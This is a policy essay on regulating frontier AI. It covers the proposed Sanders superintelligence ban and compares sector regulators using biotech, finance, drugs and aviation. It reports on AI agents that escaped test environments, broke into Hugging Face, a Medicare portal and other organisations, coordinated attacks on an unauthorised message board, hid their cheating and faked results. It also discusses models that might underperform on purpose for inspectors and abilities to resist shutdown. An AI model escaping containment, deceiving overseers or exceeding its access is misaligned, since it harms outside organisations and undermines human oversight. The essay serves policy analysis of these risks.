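1. Nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and this ban would be permanent.
2. Work on advanced AI would stop at once. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that this covers systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more. The EU uses the same figure for its heavier duties, and the FRONTIER Act uses one ten times higher.
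3. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by scientists, would write safety rules. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
4. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.
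5. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

The approval step resembles what the FDA did with IDx-DR, except that the department would also see plans before development and would have authority over systems built for any purpose. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped AI would lead to medical breakthroughs. A narrow program like IDx-DR would almost certainly fall below the compute threshold.

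The condition for ending the pause could keep it in place indefinitely. A president who opposed the department could leave posts empty. Posts could also go unfilled unintentionally, since people who understand frontier AI are scarce and the companies that employ them pay well.

A person who violated the bill's ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the government could dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. As a deterrent, dissolution is about as severe as fining the company everything it owns, and prison also threatens the people who make the decisions. But neither penalty would deter someone who expected the finished system to put them beyond the reach of the courts, so the bill relies heavily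 on stopping such a system before anyone completes it.

Some people inside the industry support the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI worries about the same dangers and credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously, but he told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

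The bill is unlikely to pass soon. In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus among lawmakers on AI legislation, and most of the leading proposals dealt with safety standards, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Like the FRONTIER Act, the Sanders bill will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### The 2025 statement

The bill is stricter than the best-known public call for a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and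 the public firmly supports the project.

The statement sets no figure for scientific agreement or public support. A government would have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree and how to measure public support. An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast, but a person could think that and still oppose a ban.

The scientific condition also raises a problem for anyone who supports a ban because superhuman AI is impossible to check. If scientists can never judge such a system, they can never reach an informed consensus that it is safe, and the temporary ban becomes permanent. If they can reach one, they can check the system after all, and the original reason for the ban no longer holds. A supporter can reasonably reply that researchers might learn to check systems during the ban, or might prove a design safe before anyone builds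 it, but this supports a long pause with a research programme rather than a permanent ban.

### Whether present systems are already covered

A ban has to describe what it forbids, and the published descriptions differ considerably. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, uses a broader definition than the release that accompanied the bill three weeks later (reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The paragraph of context published with the 2025 statement, quoted in *The perpetual technological cage*, describes a much more capable system. The last column of the table shows how each definition applies to an imaginary model that beats the average adult, but not specialists, in 60% of fields.

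| Source | How good the system must be | In how many fields | The imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance, or is easy to modify so that it does | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Probably covered |
| Sponsors' release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance | "Most domains" | Covered if "human" means an average person, but not if it means an expert |
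| Context to the 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not covered |

The early wording might cover systems that already exist. The Associated Press reports that today's frontier models expertly solve complex, multi-step problems on their own, and a prosecutor could argue that they match people across a broad range of tasks. That argument is harder to make under the later wording, because a model would have to beat people in most fields.

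Sanders and Casar also define superintelligence as a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This definition describes the danger better, because excelling in most fields is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be very dangerous. But nobody can safely test directly whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity.

The bill therefore lists warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described these as banned, while Stan describes self-modification as a sign to watch for. The difference matters because current systems already show some of these characteristics. The OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a safety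 exercise tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If deceiving people were enough for a ban, the law might forbid many current models.

Supporters could welcome that result. The sponsors cite models that hack computers, create new viruses and automate AI research as reasons for the bill. But the bill would then ban much of today's frontier AI as well as a future superhuman system, and its supporters would have to justify what would be lost.

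### Defining self-improvement

Casar said the bill also targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Many people fear this could produce superhuman AI faster than governments could respond.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a law can distinguish an AI that makes one limited improvement from an AI that improves the process for making further improvements. He asks on which side some ordinary cases fall. A programmer might use a coding agent to tidy up the software that trains the next model, or an agent might run a hundred experiments and choose the best result. In both cases AI has helped to build better AI, but a person set the goal.

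If the law covered only AI research done without human input, a company could easily avoid it by paying someone to click "approve" at each step. A law covering any use of AI in AI research would forbid tools that most developers now use every day. Lawmakers could instead limit how much of the work AI may do, but inspectors would then need a way to measure AI's share.

Vague wording does more damage in a ban than in milder rules. A company that isn't sure whether a disclosure rule covers it can file the report anyway, but an engineer who could face 20 years in prison needs to know exactly what is illegal. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning. Lorica, who generally prefers to apply existing law within each sector, thinks it is more practical to require developers to evaluate an internal model before they use it to build its successor. He adds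 that someone would still have to set the criteria, and that a developer's own assessment might not be enough.

### Other countries

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he argues that restrictions would make America lose its lead over China. Some people in the technology industry also oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied to them that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason for rules, but it does not address what China would do.

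Sanders's more relevant reply is that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. The Reagan-Gorbachev treaty, signed in 1987, succeeded partly because inspectors could count missiles and watch them being destroyed. Officials could find a large data centre fairly easily but would have more trouble establishing what its computers were calculating. The treaty also removed weapons that both sides already had and understood, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid something neither side has seen.

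Countries without frontier developers may have the most to gain from such a ban. One signatory of the 2025 statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not its benefits. Some British lawmakers have called for a ban, and the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These efforts could spread the idea, but a treaty without the United States and China would leave most leading developers free to continue.

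### If superhuman AI never arrives

Critics who think superhuman AI is a confused idea, or is decades away, see little reason to ban it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, doubt that greater ability would bring greater power. Sanders said he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be a father or grandfather asleep at the wheel. His point has some force, because banning something impossible would do very little harm by itself.

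But the bill's other measures would have drawbacks even if superhuman AI never arrived. The pause would stop work on advanced systems that might have helped doctors or engineers, and the charters would add delay afterwards. The critics' doubts are therefore a weak objection to the ban but a stronger one to the pause. The sponsors can answer that the incidents of 2026 involved existing systems, so safety rules for advanced AI would be useful either way.

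### Recognising the forbidden system

A ban would still require officials who understand AI. To enforce it, the Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to tell a forbidden system from a permitted one, and a prosecutor would have to prove in court that a system was forbidden. The developer's experts, perhaps with the system's help, would argue that the ban did not cover it.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. A model that can deceive people might also perform badly on purpose when inspectors test it.

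Suppose developers train 100 advanced models and two of them are forbidden. The department's test catches 80% of forbidden models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it would flag between six and seven models, of which about five would be legal. It would have a 64% chance of catching both forbidden models. That might be acceptable for an ordinary product, because the authorities could recall any they missed. It would not be acceptable if a single missed system could do irreversible harm, which is the premise of the ban.

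The department could avoid much of this difficulty by banning something easier to recognise, such as any training run above a certain size. Someone would still need to know enough to choose the limit, and a cautious limit would also block harmless models. If it stopped the 30 largest of the 100 models, and both forbidden ones were among them, 28 harmless models would be banned too. If one of the forbidden models were small, the ban would not cover it.

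## Whether the harms fall within any sector

People who want rules on AI developers argue that some harms from AI fall outside every sector regulator's authority. Until 2026 their examples were mostly hypothetical. That year OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' computers without permission.

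A harm can fall within a sector even when the sector's regulator has no authority over the company whose AI caused it. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records, the hospital's regulator could ask whether the hospital had protected them properly, but it would usually have no power over the company that built and ran the agent. So in each case it matters who, if anyone, had authority over the developer before the agent acted.

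### The agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of their test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

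*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how AI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack over several days. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

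Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers in that investigation to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before that week, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. That account comes from OpenAI's own technical report, so the public knows about the missed warnings only because the company admitted them.

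OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the company's production guardrails would have recognised the incident as unsafe, which implies that the tests ran without them. A regulator that inspected only the products OpenAI sold could have found those guardrails working and learned nothing about the tests.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites and told the Australian parliament it had found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

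The Australian question arose from an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, the agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took data that was not public. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

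| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
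| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those 92 days. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report within 72 hours, but to the American government. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

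### Who had authority over the developers

| Case | Authority over the developer beforehand | Who acted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No sector regulator. California could enforce its law on frontier developers. | OpenAI, the outside researchers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a US senator |
| Anthropic and three organisations | The same | Anthropic and the FTC |
| OpenAI and Medicare | No Australian body with power over AI development | Services Australia, a government review and a parliamentary committee |

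California's law came closest to covering the incidents, but under its reporting rule a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and these breaches caused neither.

Criminal law applies in every sector, but it fits these cases badly because computer crime, like fraud, generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to enter the Medicare portal. According to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), which summarises Australian press reports, OpenAI probably committed no offence under current Australian law. No court has tested that view. The federal police opened no case, saying that nobody had formally reported a crime.

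In the United States, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic* describes it as the first official American enforcement action to deal directly with AI agents that act on their own. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a republished New York Times report, says the agency took its first steps in the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and that it intends to demand documents and question executives. The FTC, like the Italian authority that barred ChatGPT, is a general regulator, so its inquiry does not show that a sector regulator could reach AI developers.

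The FTC's powers are also limited. The agency can act against a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. It isn't obvious which consumers were injured when an agent read Medicare statistics or broke into another technology company. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. It can obtain an order and then fine the company for breaking the order, which does little to deter the first violation. By 1 October it had announced no finding against anyone (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

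Keith adds that OpenAI's models had unexpectedly interacted with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau, though without compromising either. The SEC is a powerful regulator of companies that issue or trade securities, but the interaction with its website gave it no authority over how OpenAI trains agents.

Congress can investigate any company but cannot punish it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. The Australian committee that questioned Kwon on 6 October could not punish the company either, but its hearing produced an apology and a statement that OpenAI would support compulsory incident reporting.

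The *Terms of Reference* for a review by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet included whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter incidents involving AI. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models, which would apply even if nobody had told the agent to break the law.

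Much of this is still a plan. Ministers intend to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves impose no reporting duty and set no start date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation that asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting. The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge how well they support the new regulator.

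A defender of sector regulation could reply that the damage was small and that the victims' own regulators could have prevented it. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called the direct implications minor, and Kwon said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". If governments made public bodies, banks and hospitals secure their systems properly, they would reduce the harm done by careless developers and also by criminals, whom no rule on developers would stop. This is a good reason to improve defences, but more than 100 organisations had to deal with the consequences of one company's internal work, and it is probably cheaper for that company to contain its agents than for every organisation with a website to prepare for them.

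The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The number depends on what companies chose to reveal and on how METR counts, so it is a poor measure of how often agents do this. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models themselves. Outside researchers now get that access only if the developer agrees.

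### Harms that existing regulators handled

Regulators have had more success where a company used AI to make decisions about people or sold it as an ordinary product. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used an AI model to assess applications. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test the model for bias. The model's inputs included the average rate at which students from the applicant's college defaulted on loans, which the office said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models. The state's existing consumer protection and lending laws covered the conduct, so it didn't need a law on AI.

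Discrimination law has also reached a maker of hiring software. Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, says Workday's screening tools helped reject him for more than 100 jobs, and sued Workday instead of the employers. A federal judge decided in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. These rulings let the case proceed but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

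In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates road vehicles, opened an investigation after one of Waymo's driverless taxis drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. Schools in Austin had reported around 20 similar cases, some of them after an earlier software fix, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. The sector regulator found the problem quickly because a car passing a school bus is easy to recognise as a violation, but correcting it took longer.

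An agency can move the boundary of what it regulates, as the FDA has done with medical software. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that the band's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Whoop replied that the feature was for general wellness and kept selling it. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to let some wearable devices report blood pressure estimates for wellness purposes without FDA review. The agency had authority throughout but changed its view of which products deserved attention.

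Authority is also of little use if a government decides not to exercise it. Biased software usually harms one group more than another without anyone intending it, which American lawyers call disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The laws remained, and states and private plaintiffs such as Mobley could still sue, but the federal agencies with the relevant expertise reduced their enforcement.

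In all these cases someone had used a system in a particular field, the law already described the wrong, and the victims or the regulator could obtain records of it. Much of the harm that AI does now is probably like this. The breaches by agents differ mainly in that they happened at the developer, before there was a customer.

Some harms fall outside a sector's current rules but could be brought within them. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a mole on his arm may rely on the answer as much as he would on a diagnostic program, but the FDA has generally not treated such chatbots as medical devices if their developers don't sell them for diagnosis. The FDA could cover this harm, without a new regulatory body, if it or Congress widened the definition of a medical device, but no plausible definition would cover OpenAI's security tests.

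### Ten sectors and one model

Some harm would escape the sector regulators even if every product had a regulator. Suppose ten sectors each use an AI system with a 1% chance of serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year whether the sectors use separate systems or share one. But the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 10^20 if the systems are separate and fail independently, and 1% if the sectors share one system whose failures affect every user.

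Real arrangements would fall between these extremes. In the middle column of the table, each sector still has a 1% chance of failure, but about half of that risk comes from a flaw in a shared model and the rest from the sector's own software. In the last row, failures are assumed to make each other worse, so that twice as many failures in one year do four times the damage. The damage from a single failure is one unit.

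| | Ten separate systems | Half the risk shared | One shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one sector fails | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | one in 10^20 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected damage a year | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1 |

Sharing a system makes a year without any failure more likely, which could make the arrangement look safer than it is. The expected damage is about nine times higher because hospitals, banks and power companies would all need help at once and could not help each other. A shared model might still be worth having if it were much more reliable than ten separate ones. On these assumptions, its yearly chance of failure would have to be about 0.11% or lower for its expected damage to be no greater than theirs.

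Sector regulators have little reason to notice any of this. The banking supervisor would calculate a 1% risk in every column of the table, and so would the other nine regulators. The danger is that harms could occur in several sectors at once, and nobody is responsible for measuring that risk.

An ordinary software company has already caused a failure of this kind. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells security software, sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters on the same day. The American transport department had authority over airlines and investigated how Delta Air Lines had treated its stranded passengers, but no sector regulator had been responsible for how CrowdStrike tested its updates. Most of the computers were working again within days, but a fault without visible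 signs would have been harder to correct.

The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. A model that fails completely would fail everywhere, as the update did, but a model that gives wrong drug doses would not necessarily make bad loans. Hospitals and banks would add their own instructions, checks and staff. The risks shared across sectors are therefore likely to be outages, stolen or altered model files, and tendencies that affect everything a model does, such as deceiving the people who check its work.

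Sector regulators can trace a risk to the supplier if lawmakers let them. Since January 2025 an EU law has allowed financial supervisors to oversee technology companies that are critical to finance, and in November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other sectors could copy this. Ten regulators might then inspect the same AI developer, each checking whether the model was safe for its own field, and somebody would still have to combine their findings. A small central body could do that without taking over any of the regulators' decisions about products.

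### Genetic engineering under existing agencies

The United States has tried dividing regulation of a new technology among existing agencies before. In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its premise was that existing laws were adequate and that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics, not the process that made it. The FDA took foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture took crops that might become pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and some microorganisms.

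The National Academies of Sciences reviewed engineered crops in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were riskier to health than other foods. The framework also lasted through several administrations with updates, and no single biotechnology agency was created. That is encouraging for the hub-and-spoke model, since the framework relied on coordination between agencies that kept their own laws. The good safety record does not prove that the agencies prevented disasters, because the crops may never have been very dangerous.

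The division did leave gaps and odd fits:

- **A plant with no regulator.** The Department of Agriculture's authority depended mostly on whether developers had used genetic material from a plant pest. In 2011 it concluded that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant grass because its maker, Scotts, had used none. A developer could leave the department's jurisdiction by changing its method while producing a similar plant.
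- **A fish that counted as a drug.** The FDA treated the inserted genes of a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug. The developer had first approached the agency in the 1990s and got approval in 2015. In 2020 a federal court found that the FDA had not properly considered what would happen if the fish escaped.
- **Corn approved for only half the market.** In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency allowed StarLink corn in animal feed but not in human food, because of doubts about allergies. By 2000 it had turned up in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined people who reported reactions and found no evidence that the corn had caused them.

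StarLink corn is the closest parallel to general-purpose AI. Regulators approved it for animal feed but not for human food, and it reached human food through a supply chain that did not keep it separate from other corn. An AI model can move between uses much more easily.

The 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology did not have to cover laboratory research, because the National Institutes of Health had issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering research in 1976. The guidelines bound institutions that took the agency's money, and many companies followed them voluntarily. They applied whatever the research was for, so American biotechnology had something like a cross-cutting rule on development alongside its sector rules on products. Because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, an argument that cites the framework as a reason to leave AI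 to sector regulators is incomplete without the guidelines.

The comparison with AI is weak in other ways too. An engineered crop or animal has one purpose and takes years to develop, so when a regulator spends two decades reviewing a salmon, it delays only that product. Crops can spread, but they do not try to evade containment. And in the 1980s the agencies already had legal power to require permission before companies sold drugs or pesticides. Most of the agencies that deal with AI do not have that power.

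### Divided supervision before the financial crisis

Finance is the usual example of what goes wrong when several regulators share a subject. Before 2008, American banks answered to one of several federal agencies or to a state, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised securities firms, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervised futures, and the states supervised insurers. A 2000 law kept most privately negotiated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, largely outside the authority of both the SEC and the CFTC.

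American International Group (AIG), an insurer, fell into a gap between financial regulators. One of its subsidiaries sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. Some covered tens of billions of dollars of securities backed partly by risky mortgages. State insurance regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies but not this subsidiary. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, was responsible for the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank. When the mortgage securities lost value in 2008, AIG could not meet its obligations, and the government committed up to $182 billion to save it.

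This supports the claim that a danger can lie outside every regulator's field even when several regulators oversee the company. It also supports the concern about shared models. Banks, pension funds and insurers had all relied on a few credit rating agencies, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The same mistake therefore hurt institutions with separate supervisors at the same time.

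Division was not the only cause. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, concluded in 2011 that regulators had often had powers they did not use. The Federal Reserve, for example, had the power to restrict abusive mortgage lending from 1994 but did not adopt strong rules until July 2008. Lenders could also change supervisors. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, and many critics thought it wanted a gentler regulator.

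Britain's experience is the best evidence that a single regulator would not have been enough. From 2001, its Financial Services Authority supervised banks, insurers and investment firms together. In 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on short-term borrowing, and in 2008 the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland. Parliament abolished the authority and divided its work between two new bodies in 2013.

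Congress kept most of the separate financial agencies, abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and added the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the agencies. The council can place a company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its failure could endanger the whole system. This adds an entity-based rule to sector regulation, much like the arrangement Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for AI developers. The council used the power on four companies, including AIG, but by the end of 2018 none remained under it. A government that gave an AI body similar powers could also let them go unused.

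The 2008 crisis is a better guide to how regulators divide responsibility than to how AI might fail. Supervisors knew what an insolvent company looked like and could learn from centuries of bank runs, whereas nobody has much experience with AI agents that attack computers on their own initiative. AIG's losses were also financial, so the government could cover them within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve eventually got back more than they put in.

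## Whether regulators can govern firms that know more than they do

Regulators usually know less than the firms they oversee. The supervisors who missed the danger at AIG knew less about its contracts than the traders who sold them. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does, and a drug company has often studied a compound for years before the FDA sees it. Flying and medicines are fairly safe anyway, because regulators have methods that don't require them to know as much as the firm. But every method requires officials to be able to judge something, and they fail when they cannot.

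The knowledge gap between companies and officials is wider in AI than in most industries. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that older industries relied on published chemistry, biology and engineering, and their patents had to explain how an invention worked. Even if a carmaker kept a method secret, a regulator could still buy the car and crash it. Frontier developers keep their best methods secret, and universities cannot afford to train frontier models of their own. No established science predicts how a new model will behave, so even the developers have to find out by testing. A disclosure law could give officials what the companies know, but it would not reveal behavior that the companies have not yet discovered.

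### Making the company prove its product

In 1960 an American company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not know that it harmed unborn children, but she thought the company's evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. By the time doctors abroad discovered the danger, late in 1961, the drug had injured thousands of children. Very few of them were in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it. Kelsey did not need to know more about the drug than the company did, because the law let her refuse approval until the company's evidence satisfied her.

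Since 1962 companies have also had to prove, with well-controlled trials, that a drug works. The FDA then had the National Academy of Sciences review the drugs the agency had approved earlier on evidence of safety alone. The FDA eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, or about three in ten, to be ineffective, though doctors had been prescribing them for years without noticing that they didn't work.

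A controlled trial can correct experts because it measures results without relying on anyone's theory of the drug. In the late 1980s, many cardiologists gave encainide or flecainide to heart attack patients with irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The FDA had already approved both drugs because they made heartbeats more regular, but survival mattered more to patients.

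Officials using this method must be able to choose the right outcome, recognise a badly designed trial and detect false data, but they do not need to understand why a product works. This makes the method promising for superhuman AI in medicine. In a trial that counted deaths and recoveries, a program would not score worse for disagreeing with human specialists, as it might in the retinopathy trial.

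Trials are much worse at detecting rare harms. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people therefore cannot rule out a side effect that affects one person in 2,000. Trials can also miss harms that develop slowly. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among its users. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

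### Letting the company's own staff inspect

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long authorised employees of manufacturers to approve some of the work on its behalf. Under this system, US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was a major regulatory failure. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

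Several official inquiries examined the certification:

- **Boeing withheld a test result.** Boeing assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted activation of MCAS within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA.
- **Key officials didn't know what the software had become.** During development Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.
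- **The FAA could not form its own view.** An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency's limited involvement and poor awareness of MCAS had left it unable to assess Boeing's work independently. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

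An official who delegates inspection must be able to tell which parts of a design are too important to delegate. The FAA could not do that for MCAS because the officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The agency also reacted slowly to the evidence from the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia three months later.

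### What trials could show and certification could not

The FDA can see most of what it cares about before millions of people take a drug, whereas the failures that matter in aviation are too rare to appear in test flights. This difference is more important than the burden of proof, which does not explain the different results. Boeing had to prove that its aircraft was safe, just as a drug company must prove that its drug is.

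Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To establish that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, Boeing would have had to fly three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day more than 800 years. The FAA must therefore rely on the manufacturer's analysis of what could go wrong, and an error in one assumption, such as how fast pilots react, can invalidate the whole analysis.

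But a rare disaster may depend on something that officials can test. Asking a few dozen airline pilots to handle an MCAS failure in a simulator would have been cheap. Drug reviewers are better placed to notice when such a test is missing, because they usually discuss the plan for a major trial with the company before it begins and can reanalyse individual patients' data afterwards. The FAA, by contrast, mostly received Boeing's conclusions.

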